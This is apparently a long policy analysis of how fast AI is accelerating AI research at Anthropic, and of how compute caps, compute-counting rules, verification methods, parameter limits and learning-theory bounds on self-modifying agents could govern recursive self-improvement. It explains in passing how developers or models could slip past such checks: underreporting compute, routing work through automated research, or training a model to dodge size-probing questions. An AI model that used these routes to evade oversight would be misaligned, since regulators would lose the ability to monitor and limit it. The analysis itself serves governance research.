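METR relied publicly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR said the figure may have dropped because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

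From all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The unreleased models matter to this conclusion because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but the unreleased ones do not.

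METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic researchers saw "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. An outsider would need roughly these two things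 to work out A and the elasticity. However, METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If a shortage of experiment compute were already severely slowing Anthropic, METR should have seen signs of it, so the finding counts against a very low elasticity. But it doesn't show what would happen under a cap, because Anthropic has been free to buy more chips and may have avoided a visible shortage that way.

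Anthropic's public statements had been more reserved. In its August risk report, the company wrote that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems fair.

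The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), meeting it requires that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that automation be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thinks it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

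### How much of the speedup came from compute

Cotra uses METR's result to estimate how much AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on algorithms, so doubling overall progress through algorithms alone requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally and the elasticity is 1, research input rises only with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of the speedup:

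2² = 4 to 3² = 9

Sustaining the faster pace takes more research labour than starting it, because the easy ideas run out sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now multiplies research labour about tenfold. She describes this as every researcher experiencing ten days for each calendar day, which is worth more than giving each one nine assistants. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiplier of about twelve.

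The calculation depends heavily on the elasticity Cotra assumes. With equal weights and fixed experiment compute, tripling research input takes nine times the labour if the elasticity is 1 and about six times if it is 2. If it is 0.5, no amount of labour is enough. So if AI labour alone made algorithms improve three times as fast, experiments can't be as strict a bottleneck as an elasticity of 0.5 implies.

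But Anthropic's experiment compute probably did not stay fixed. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and compute for experiments is a separate matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more compute as well. Tadepalli uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

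labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

To double progress with labour alone, a company needs 3.5 times as much labour. If it also doubles its research compute, it needs only twice as much labour. Labour then accounts for 55% of the gain in research input and compute for 45%. Applying that 55% to the 80% that METR attributes to AI would give AI a share of 44%. Tadepalli likewise concludes that the share is below half, and says that the result does not depend on this formula.

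A cap on research compute would have prevented the part of the speedup that came from Anthropic's extra compute, even if Anthropic bought that compute because AI had made it worth buying. It is reasonable to credit AI for that part in a history of the speedup, but the credit matters much less to a regulator. Tadepalli sees this as a reason to favor such caps. However, the argument starts from Anthropic's incentives, and a longer public record of the company's research compute would be better evidence.

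### Long tasks and good judgment

Researchers can learn more from a fixed compute budget if they choose their experiments well. Davidson's argument depends on AI becoming good at choosing experiments, but this is one of the skills for which the evidence is weakest.

In METR's next report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on skills relevant to AI research. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. In METR's original tests, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

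Models were weaker on tasks that called for judgment than on coding. In one such task, they designed new evaluations of AI, and the METR researchers who scored these found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, this is because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, and is hard to apply to decisions such as choosing a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong.

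In terms of the growth model, AI labour is now abundant for some parts of research but still scarce for others. Agents can write and debug thousands of experiments, which uses up compute faster. They are less able to pick out the fifty worth running, which would save compute. For now, compute is therefore more of a bottleneck than one would expect from the total amount of AI labour, and the shortage of people with good judgment remains a separate bottleneck.

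A better model could quickly bring AI's research judgment up to the level of its coding. AI labour would then become a better substitute for experiments, and a compute cap that once stopped the feedback loop may only slow it. A regulator therefore could not safely rely in 2028 on an elasticity of substitution measured in 2026.

### A ceiling on runs or a cap on research compute

The growth model gives a strong reason to prefer a cap on all research compute to a ceiling on individual training runs. Under a ceiling on runs, both L and K can still grow, since the company can keep buying chips for both.

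| If labour and experiments are | Ceiling on training runs alone | Cap on all research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Complements (elasticity 0.5) | The company can keep the loop going by adding chips | The loop stops, and growth slows |
| In between (elasticity 1) | The company can speed up the loop by adding chips | Growth accelerates only if m times labour's share exceeds b |
| Substitutes (elasticity 2) | The loop can accelerate even without new chips, if m exceeds b | The loop slows, then can accelerate if m exceeds b |

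A ceiling on the size of runs could even relieve a shortage of experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's alternative model, compute is scarce because frontier-scale experiments keep getting larger, and a ceiling would stop that growth. A company that doubled its hardware could then run twice as many experiments at the largest permitted size. Without the ceiling, the growing size of the frontier model might use up the whole increase.

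The ceiling still helps in two ways. It prevents researchers from discovering methods that only show an advantage in larger runs, and it limits how much compute they can use with the methods they do find. The second effect holds at any elasticity but weakens as A rises. A rule based on pretraining loss would at least account for part of that rise.

A cap on research compute has to include inference to work in this way. If it covered only experiments, the company could add agents without limit, which would hardly help at an elasticity of 0.5 but would help a great deal at 2. The cap also has to be an absolute amount. If it were a share of the company's hardware, research input would grow in proportion to that hardware at any elasticity, which would remove the bottleneck that was supposed to stop the loop.

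## What compute to count and how to verify it

Every limit on compute needs a rule for what goes into the total. The formula C = 6ND covers the compute used to train a model on a body of text. A developer in 2026 also uses compute to write some of that text, to let the model attempt problems, to run experiments that fail, and to run agents that write the training code. The recorded total for one model can differ sixfold depending on which of these a rule includes. Someone must also check the total, and so far most checks rely on developers' own reports.

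### What the European and Californian rules include

The most detailed counting rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the AI Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines. The general rule is that providers should "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", subject to a list of exceptions.

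California's rule is much shorter. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specialized set of examples.)

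| Activity | Commission's guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning by the original developer | Counts, even after release | Counts |
| Fine-tuning by another company | Makes that company a provider only above a third of the original compute | Counts, with no minimum fraction |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts, unless the data are public | Not mentioned |
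| Distillation from a larger model | Generating private training data with the larger model counts, but training the larger model does not | Not mentioned |
| Discarded experiments | Do not count if they help only by teaching people something | Not mentioned |
| Inference after release | Does not count | Does not count |

In reinforcement learning, a model has to produce an attempt before the training program can reward it, and producing attempts may take far more computation than learning from them. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero. This DeepMind program learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move in its practice games, and only about 10^11 to learn from that move.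 Counting just the learning would miss more than 99% of the computation.

Synthetic data can inflate the total in the same way. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Suppose the model that generates the samples is the same size as the model trained on them. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, and the developer generates ten tokens for each one it keeps. Each kept token therefore takes 20 FLOP per parameter to generate and another 6 to train on. The compute for that part of the training is then 26ND instead of 6ND, more than four times as much.

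Erben and colleagues had recommended leaving most synthetic data out of the compute count. A developer can reuse the same data for many models, and an auditor often can't tell whether a machine wrote a text, let alone which machine. Despite these difficulties, the Commission included synthetic data because the Act's recital names it, and exempted only publicly accessible data.

When a developer distills a larger model, or teacher, into a smaller one, the guidelines don't count the compute used to train the teacher. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for counting it and reports that the Commission's draft guidelines did so. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 10^26 FLOP, then distills it into a small model using 5 × 10^24. The small model falls below the European threshold even if it is nearly as good as the teacher. If the company never puts the teacher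 on the market, the Act's duties may not apply to the teacher either.

The exemption does have a practical justification. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated answers, was built with 17 models, many of them from companies that don't disclose their training compute. Nobody could work out how much compute went into training all those models, or how much of it to assign to a model trained on the dataset.

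### The one-third rule

The Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model, from the start of the main pretraining run onwards, as work on the same model. The total compute can therefore keep growing after release, and the developer has to keep tracking it.

A different company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find or estimate that figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which for a model with systemic risk is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to use less compute than the cutoff, according to its *General FAQ*.

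DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 suggests that a one-third threshold is too high for the kind of training that now matters most, though it is only one example. According to Erben and colleagues, DeepSeek used roughly 20% of R1's compute budget on post-training, a quarter of what it used on pretraining. Another company that post-trained somebody else's pretrained model in the same way would stay below the threshold, even though the improvement in reasoning was disproportionately large for the compute used.

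A company that adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training to a model trained with 8 × 10^24 becomes a provider, because it has added more than a third of the original compute. Under the guidelines, developers who start from existing parameters also count the compute that produced them. The total is then 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold for systemic risk.

### When the predecessor does the research

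Companies use a great deal of compute for purposes other than training the models they release. In their forecast, Kumar and Manning assumed that training released models would take 40% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026, leaving 60% for experiments, inference and other uses.

The guidelines exempt compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". One of the Commission's examples is exploratory research that leads to more efficient training. Erben and colleagues also favor leaving out discarded experiments, which they see as advancing the field in general, much as earlier published research does. The words "by humans" made little difference when people did all the research, but they make a large one if an AI system runs the experiments, reads the results and rewrites the training code.

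Suppose a company trains a new model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Its predecessor had already spent 10^26 FLOP writing the code, generating the data and running the experiments. If only direct training counts, the recorded total is 2 × 10^25. If the predecessor's work counts too, the total is

2 × 10^25 + 10^26 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

SB 53's rule names only training and modifications, so the lower total presumably applies and the successor is not a frontier model. With the higher total, it would be. In Europe, both totals exceed 10^25, so the presumption of systemic risk applies either way. If direct training had taken, say, 5 × 10^24, the presumption would depend on which compute the rule counts.

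The guidelines could support several totals. The private training data clearly count. If the predecessor used 3 × 10^25 of its 10^26 FLOP to generate them, the total is at least 5 × 10^25. The experiments are exempt if a person studied the results and improved the training method. If the predecessor made the improvement by itself, no person learnt from the experiments, so they seem to count under the general rule. The Commission probably did not have this case in mind when it wrote the exemption in July 2025. It has said that the list of exemptions may change as the technology does.

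Counting only direct training gives companies a reason to move compute into automated research. A company with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP available could use it all for one training run and record all of it, or divide it between automated research and training, as in the example, and record a sixth. If the research goes well, dividing the compute may also produce the better model. The rule would then reward the activity that people worried about recursive self-improvement most want to slow down.

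Counting the predecessor's work removes that reward, but it would also give companies a reason to keep people doing the research, since a person's idea adds no FLOP to the count and an AI system's idea adds whatever the system used to find it. Some regulators might welcome that. Companies would also have a reason to run fewer experiments, including those on safety. The Commission exempts purely diagnostic work such as red-teaming, but a broader exemption for safety would be hard to police. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety-oriented training because it often improves capabilities as well.

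Someone would also have to decide how much of the research compute to count toward each model that benefits from it. If five successors use the new training method and a fifth of the 10^26 FLOP counts toward each, the total for each falls to 4 × 10^25, back below California's threshold. If the full amount counts toward each, the same research is counted five times. The predecessor also benefited from research by the model before it. Aguirre's proposal counts back only to the last significant change by a person, which leaves regulators to decide what is significant.

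A regulator could avoid most of these problems by asking for both the direct training compute of each model and the company's total research compute over a fixed period. The training figures would remain comparable with older ones. The company total would include the predecessor's 10^26 FLOP once, no matter who learnt from the experiments or how many models benefited. Anthropic must already track its research compute, since it has published the share that goes to safety.

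### Why inference escapes

Running a model for longer can make it more capable without adding anything to its training compute. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming problem on 2% of its attempts, and a test can identify a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.98^n

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, 100 independent attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 87%. The user pays for 100 times as much inference, but the recorded training compute stays the same. Real models tend to repeat their mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. A model can also reason longer before it answers, which helps even on some problems where no test can check the result.

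The philosopher Toby Ord has made the best-known argument about what this means for governance. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he explains that the effects depend on whether developers use the extra inference after release or as part of training. He compares pretraining to sending an employee through school and university, and inference to giving that employee more time on the job.

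If most of the growth comes after release, training thresholds lose much of their value, because a model's training compute no longer indicates what a well-funded user can get out of it. The original version of Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* predicted that a rapid shift of this kind would derail governance by training thresholds. The October 2025 version (Ord, 2025) treats that outcome as a possibility.

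Ord also describes some reassuring effects. If the first human-level models need a lot of inference, they will be expensive to run, and their arrival will have less impact than if a company could immediately run millions of copies. Stolen or openly published model files also become somewhat less important, since whoever has them still needs the chips to run the model at length.

Inference during training is more ambiguous. A model can reach better answers by reasoning for a long time than it could give immediately. The developer then trains the next model to give those answers quickly, lets that model reason for a long time, and repeats the process. AlphaGo Zero improved in roughly this way, and Ord considers this process a possible form of recursive self-improvement. The Commission's rules at least count this inference, because it produces training data.

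They don't count inference after release, and neither do the other regimes in Ansari's September 2026 survey (the revoked American executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice). The California and New York laws, which the survey's table leaves out, also have thresholds that depend on training compute.

One reason for the gap is that the developer often doesn't control the inference. Erben and colleagues leave it out because the companies and people who use a model decide how to run it. Simply adding it to the training total would also be misleading. A billion answers of 1,000 tokens each, from a model with 10^11 parameters, take

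10^9 × 10^3 × (2 × 10^11) = 2 × 10^23 FLOP

A popular chatbot could use that much inference compute on easy questions without becoming any more capable, while the same amount used on one difficult problem might produce something new. A useful rule would therefore have to account for how much inference a system uses on a single task, or how quickly it runs. The proposed speed ceilings partly address this.

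Ansari also rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, and found that 15 already have a commercial technical basis. But that rating applies only if the company running the model cooperates, and none of the 20 is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Checking individual queries also intrudes on users' privacy in a way that checking a training run does not.

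For AI research, however, the developer is the user, so it decides how many agents to run and for how long, and it has the records. Counting the inference it uses for research is much more practical than counting every customer's, which is another reason to report research compute at the company level.

### Checking a reported total

Some methods for checking a total are much more ready than others. The table combines the Commission's rules with assessments by Erben and colleagues, Ansari, and Koopmanschap and Barten.

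| Method | Status in 2026 | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic from architecture and data | In use | Whether the total fits the model the developer describes |
| Developer's hardware records | In use | Whether the total fits the chips and the length of the run |
| Developer's report to a regulator | Required in the EU above the threshold | What the developer is willing to state officially |
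| Cloud provider's records | Exist for billing, but regulators' access is legally unclear | An upper limit on what a customer could have computed |
| Power monitoring | Exists, but gives only rough estimates | Roughly how much computing a site does |
| Tamper-resistant meters on chips | Proposal that needs more research | How many operations each chip performed |
| Permanent inspectors under a treaty | Proposal | Whether declared chips do the declared work |

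The arithmetic uses C = 6ND or a more exact count of the operations in the model's design. The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = number of chips × seconds × rated speed × share of rated speed achieved

Comparing the two can expose errors. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 H100 chips. The architecture and data imply about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. An H100 is rated at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so at 40% of that speed the chips together perform

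16,384 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s

The run should then take about 68 days. If the records showed a three-week run, something would have to be wrong, because the chips would have needed to exceed their rated speed.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both and that regulators use the geometric mean. The European Commission lets providers choose either method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A provider that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore have used 1.17 × 10^25. An error of this size is tolerable for a trigger threshold, where the rest of the law can correct mistakes, but a ceiling would need a safety margin.

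Hardware records include everything the chips did, which helps with complicated training procedures, but they don't separate computation that counts from computation that doesn't. Arithmetic estimates are easier to compare between models, but they depend on knowing which parameters were active and how much data the developer generated and discarded.

Both methods use the developer's own figures, so their results can agree and still be wrong. In Europe, a provider's notification to the Commission should give the estimate to two significant figures and describe how the provider made it. The provider must also keep documentation on its computing resources and energy use, which the Commission's AI Office can request. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office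 has so far worked mainly through technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when these are not enough.

Ansari's April 2026 survey of hardware mechanisms found that none of the EU, the United States or the UK had established an independent technical way to verify reported compute. Employees who see a false report are one of the few other sources of information, and the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to them.

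Erben and colleagues suggest another check that needs no access to the company. Since compute correlates with performance, a regulator could look into any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 shows the weakness of this method, because a regulator would have had to find out whether Anthropic was underreporting its compute or training more efficiently than its competitors. Cases like this will become more common if AI systems find better algorithms that their developers keep secret.

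### Records outside the developer's control

Cloud providers already know which chips a customer rents, for how long, and how the chips are connected, because they need this information for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable now. Software can also recognize AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures in one set of tests. Those tests assumed a cooperative setting, and nobody has systematically tested such software against a customer who tries to mislead it.

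Chip-hours multiplied by rated speed give an upper limit on what a customer could have computed. This measure suits a cap on a company's total research compute better than a threshold for each model. The records can show that a customer had 20,000 chips for three months, but not how much of that time went into the successor, discarded experiments or the predecessor's coding. In the earlier example, the records could confirm that the company used at least 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP of capacity, but choosing between the two recorded totals would still require the developer's internal logs.

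Cloud records are also less independent when the cloud provider and the AI developer are the same company, as at Google. Jurisdiction is another problem for the EU, because about three quarters of the world's data centers are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers request records from their cloud providers to prove compliance.

Electricity meters can roughly check the records. A large training run draws a lot of power for weeks, and inspectors can convert energy use into an approximate number of operations. But weather models and molecular simulations also keep large computers busy for long periods. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would mistake such work for AI training, so power monitoring is more useful for deciding where to look than for proving a violation.

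### Chips that count and inspectors who watch

A meter on the chip would measure operations directly. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, memory use and network traffic. Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them suitable only if the chip's operator cooperates. For stronger assurance, engineers have proposed a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure that would monitor everything entering and leaving the AI chip. Another design would spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. When the allowance ran out, the chip would need a new license to continue.

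No such system yet meets the standard a treaty would require. Ansari cites one estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the chips into use. If the leading chip companies started now, enough chips would be in use some time between 2032 and 2034. On most estimates of algorithmic progress, a compute limit set in 2026 would have to be lowered several times before then.

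Even a perfect meter would measure only how much computation a chip performed, not whether it was training a successor or answering customers. Several treaty proposals would have inspectors rerun part of a declared training run and check that it produces the same parameters. This can show that the declared run is genuine, and inspectors with access to the rest of the data center could then ask what the remaining chips were doing.

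Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors, often with tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. If inspectors still couldn't tell what a facility was doing, they could have the power turned off. Koopmanschap and Barten think such measures would be technically sufficient for facilities under monitoring, though they leave aside the legal and commercial obstacles. No international inspectorate of this kind exists. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 showed that a company can let outsiders examine internal data on training compute, but the assessment was voluntary, covered research progress, and did not verify the company's count of operations.

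A worldwide limit also requires regulators to know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch identified the facilities housing just 15% of the total, though it looked only for large facilities. Governments with access to sales records and intelligence could do better.

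Any count will leave out computation at small, unmonitored sites that regulators don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as violations require less compute, the search for hidden capacity will fail before other parts of enforcement do. Hidden sites are a more serious problem for a worldwide ceiling than for a cap on the leading companies, which do most of their computing in large data centers that are hard to hide.

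## Limits on model size and hypothesis-class complexity

A limit on model size would avoid many of the counting problems that come with limits on compute. Anyone with access to a trained model's file can see how large it is, whereas a computation is hard to reconstruct after it has finished. The simplest version limits the number of parameters. A more ambitious version, from learning theory, limits the range of patterns that a model could represent in principle. A theorem published in 2026 gives this second kind of limit a special role for AI systems that rewrite themselves.

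### Parameter counts in law

Annex XIII of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act lists the criteria that the Commission must consider before it designates a model as posing systemic risk. The first is the number of parameters, for which the Act sets no threshold. The Act does set one for reach, and presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users have access to it.

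Under one of the Act's recitals, as quoted in the European Commission's guidance, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. The Commission's working test uses compute instead. A model meets it if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, images or video. The Commission describes this as the compute typically used to train a billion-parameter model on a large dataset. By C = 6ND, where C is training compute, N is parameters and D is training tokens, that dataset would be about 17 trillion tokens.

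In the United States, the revoked Executive Order 14110 defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by size. The Commerce Department's NTIA reproduces the definition, which required "at least tens of billions of parameters". Llama 3 8B would have been too small to qualify, although it outperformed Falcon 180B, which met the size requirement.

### What the count leaves out

Many current models are mixtures of experts. They contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, so a cap on model size has to specify which count it limits. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, compared both counts with how many obscure facts such models could recall. The total count explained 67% of the variation in recall, and the active count explained 41%.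 However, the active count determines how much arithmetic each token takes. A cap on active parameters would let a developer add experts without limit, while a cap on total parameters would treat DeepSeek-V3 as 18 times the size of a conventional model that does the same arithmetic per token.

Developers also choose how precisely to store each parameter. A model with a hundred billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 4 bits reduces this to 50 gigabytes, often with only a small loss of quality. The parameter count is the same for both versions.

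A cap on parameters also does not limit the amount of training data. A developer with 10^26 FLOP and a cap of 10^11 parameters could train on about 1.7 × 10^14 tokens, eleven times as many as Meta used for Llama 3 8B. Returns would diminish, and the developer might run out of good text, but the model would keep improving for some time.

For AI research, a size cap could even backfire, because small models take less compute to run. The company in the earlier example could run a million copies of a model with 10^11 parameters. If a cap limited the company to models with 10^10 parameters, the same chips could run about ten million copies. Each copy would be weaker at first, but the company could narrow the difference by training the small model for longer.

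An agent can also use resources outside the model, such as a database for looking up facts, tools for running code and notes saved for later. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, let agents rewrite their own prompts, memory, tools and workflows while the underlying language models' parameters stayed the same. With the best method, scores on two reading benchmarks and one programming benchmark rose by an average of 25 percentage points. A limit on parameters would not have affected these gains.

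Running many small models together is a less promising way around a cap. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, prove that picking the best answer from several agents can't beat the best result that one of them could eventually reach alone, although it gets there faster. A majority vote can do better, but only if the agents fail on different tasks. The researchers tested 30 agents from one family of models on 55 software problems, and on 23 of those problems more than half of the agents failed. The agents were very similar, so a mix of models from different companies might do better.

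### Capability per parameter

Developers keep fitting more ability into the same number of parameters. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures this as capability density, which is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match a given model, divided by the number that model actually has. A model with 4 billion parameters that performs as well as a reference model with 8 billion has a density of 2. On five widely used benchmarks, the highest density among open models released since 2023 doubled about every 3.3 months. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), a group at Tsinghua University fitted this trend to 29 models.

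At that rate, density rises about twelvefold a year. A cap of 100 billion parameters meant to hold capability constant would have to fall to 8 billion after one year and 650 million after two. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls slightly more slowly, by a factor of ten each year. Some of the difference may come from developers training small models on more text, which saves parameters without saving compute.

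The Tsinghua group notes that the exact rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference model, so it shouldn't be relied on much. Li illustrates the trend with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. That tenfold gain in three years is a doubling about every 11 months, which is much slower.

Li also found that one kind of ability, factual recall, has not become denser. The test had 1,400 factual questions in seven grades of obscurity, such as the year a little-known museum opened. Across 100 open models with known release dates, newer models recalled no measurably larger share of the facts than older models of the same size. The data clearly ruled out gains at the Densing Law's rate. A model can work out the answer to a logic problem, but it has to store the year a museum opened because it can't derive it. If the year could be any of about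 500, storing it takes about 9 bits, and models hold roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

A parameter cap would limit how many facts a model can store more than how well it reasons. This makes it poorly suited to slowing AI research, because an agent can look up facts the model hasn't stored.

Li's questions can also help estimate a model's size when the developer keeps that size secret, as the leading companies do. After calibration on 93 open models, the estimates are accurate to within about a factor of 3. A company could make a model look smaller by training it to decline such questions, so a regulator would do better to inspect the model file.

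### Hypothesis classes and VC dimension

A rule could instead limit the complexity of the hypothesis class, which is the set of all predictors that a learner could output. For a network with a fixed design, the class contains the predictor produced by each setting of the parameters. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way.

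A learner can label points on a sheet of paper by drawing one straight line and marking everything on one side "yes" and everything on the other "no". Lines can produce all 2^3 = 8 possible labelings of three points at the corners of a triangle, but they cannot do this for any set of four points. For example, no line can separate two opposite corners of a square from the other two. The VC dimension of straight lines, which is the largest number of points they can label in every possible way, is therefore 3, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains. In a space with d dimensions, where a flat surface replaces the line, the VC dimension is d + 1.

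Flexibility has a cost. A class that can label m examples in every possible way can also fit m examples whose labels are pure noise, so a perfect score on those examples gives no reason to expect a good score on new ones. If the class has VC dimension K and the learner has m examples, then with high probability its error rate on those examples differs from its true error rate by at most roughly

√(K/m)

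The bound holds for every predictor in the class at once. It is also distribution-free, meaning it holds for any process that generates the examples, as long as each example is an independent draw from that process. A class is learnable in this sense if some fixed number of examples is enough for every such process, which is true exactly when the class's VC dimension is finite.

### When an agent can change its own hypothesis class

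Classical learning theory assumes that the hypothesis class is fixed. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) study what happens when the learner can change it. They distinguish five kinds of self-modification.

| Kind | What the agent changes | Effect on learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | How it trains, such as step sizes and when to stop | Cannot rescue a class with infinite VC dimension |
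| Representational | The set of predictors available to it | Direct |
| Architectural | Layers, width, connections and memory access | Depends on the class that the new design creates |
| Substrate | The machine it runs on | None between ordinary computers, but a switch to fixed, finite memory can destroy learnability |
| Metacognitive | The procedure that selects and approves changes | Depends on which classes the procedure lets the agent reach |

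The agent in their model makes a change whenever it can prove that the change would immediately raise its score on its own measure of success. This resembles the Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a self-improving program that Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2005. The reachable set consists of all the predictors in the agent's initial hypothesis class and in every class it can reach through a sequence of changes that its rule permits. Under the theorem, self-modification preserves distribution-free learnability if and only if the reachable set has a finite VC dimension.

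For one direction of the proof, suppose the collection has VC dimension K. The bound √(K/m) on the gap between training error and true error then holds for all its predictors at once. Whichever class the agent ends up in, the predictor with the lowest training error therefore has nearly the lowest true error in that class. To get within ε of the best, the agent needs on the order of K/ε² examples, however often it has rewritten itself.

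For the other direction, suppose the VC dimension is infinite. Then for any number of examples m, there are 2m points that the reachable predictors can label in every possible way. Let a coin flip decide the label of each point, and let the examples be random draws from these points. After m draws, the agent has seen at most half of them. It can only guess the labels of the others and gets half of those guesses wrong on average, so its expected error is at least ¼. Some reachable predictor makes no errors, but the agent cannot identify it. Since this holds for any m, no amount of data is enough for every process.

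An agent can lose the guarantee through a series of small changes. Suppose, for example, that it labels a number x "yes" if a polynomial of degree k is positive at x. It can label k + 1 points in any way, but it can't give k + 2 points alternating labels because the polynomial changes sign at most k times. The VC dimension is therefore k + 1. Now suppose the agent raises the degree by one whenever that improves its fit. Each class it uses has a finite VC dimension, but the union of all the classes it could reach has an infinite one. With 150 examples, the agent can fit any labels once it reaches degree 149.

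An earlier version of the paper, *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (2025), required only that each class the agent moves through stay under a common complexity limit. The current version applies the limit to all the classes taken together, because limiting each one separately is not enough. A class with a single predictor has a VC dimension of 0, since it can label a point in only one way, but an agent that moved between such classes could still reach every possible predictor. A regulator who checked only the complexity of each new design could miss this.

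### The Two-Gate rule

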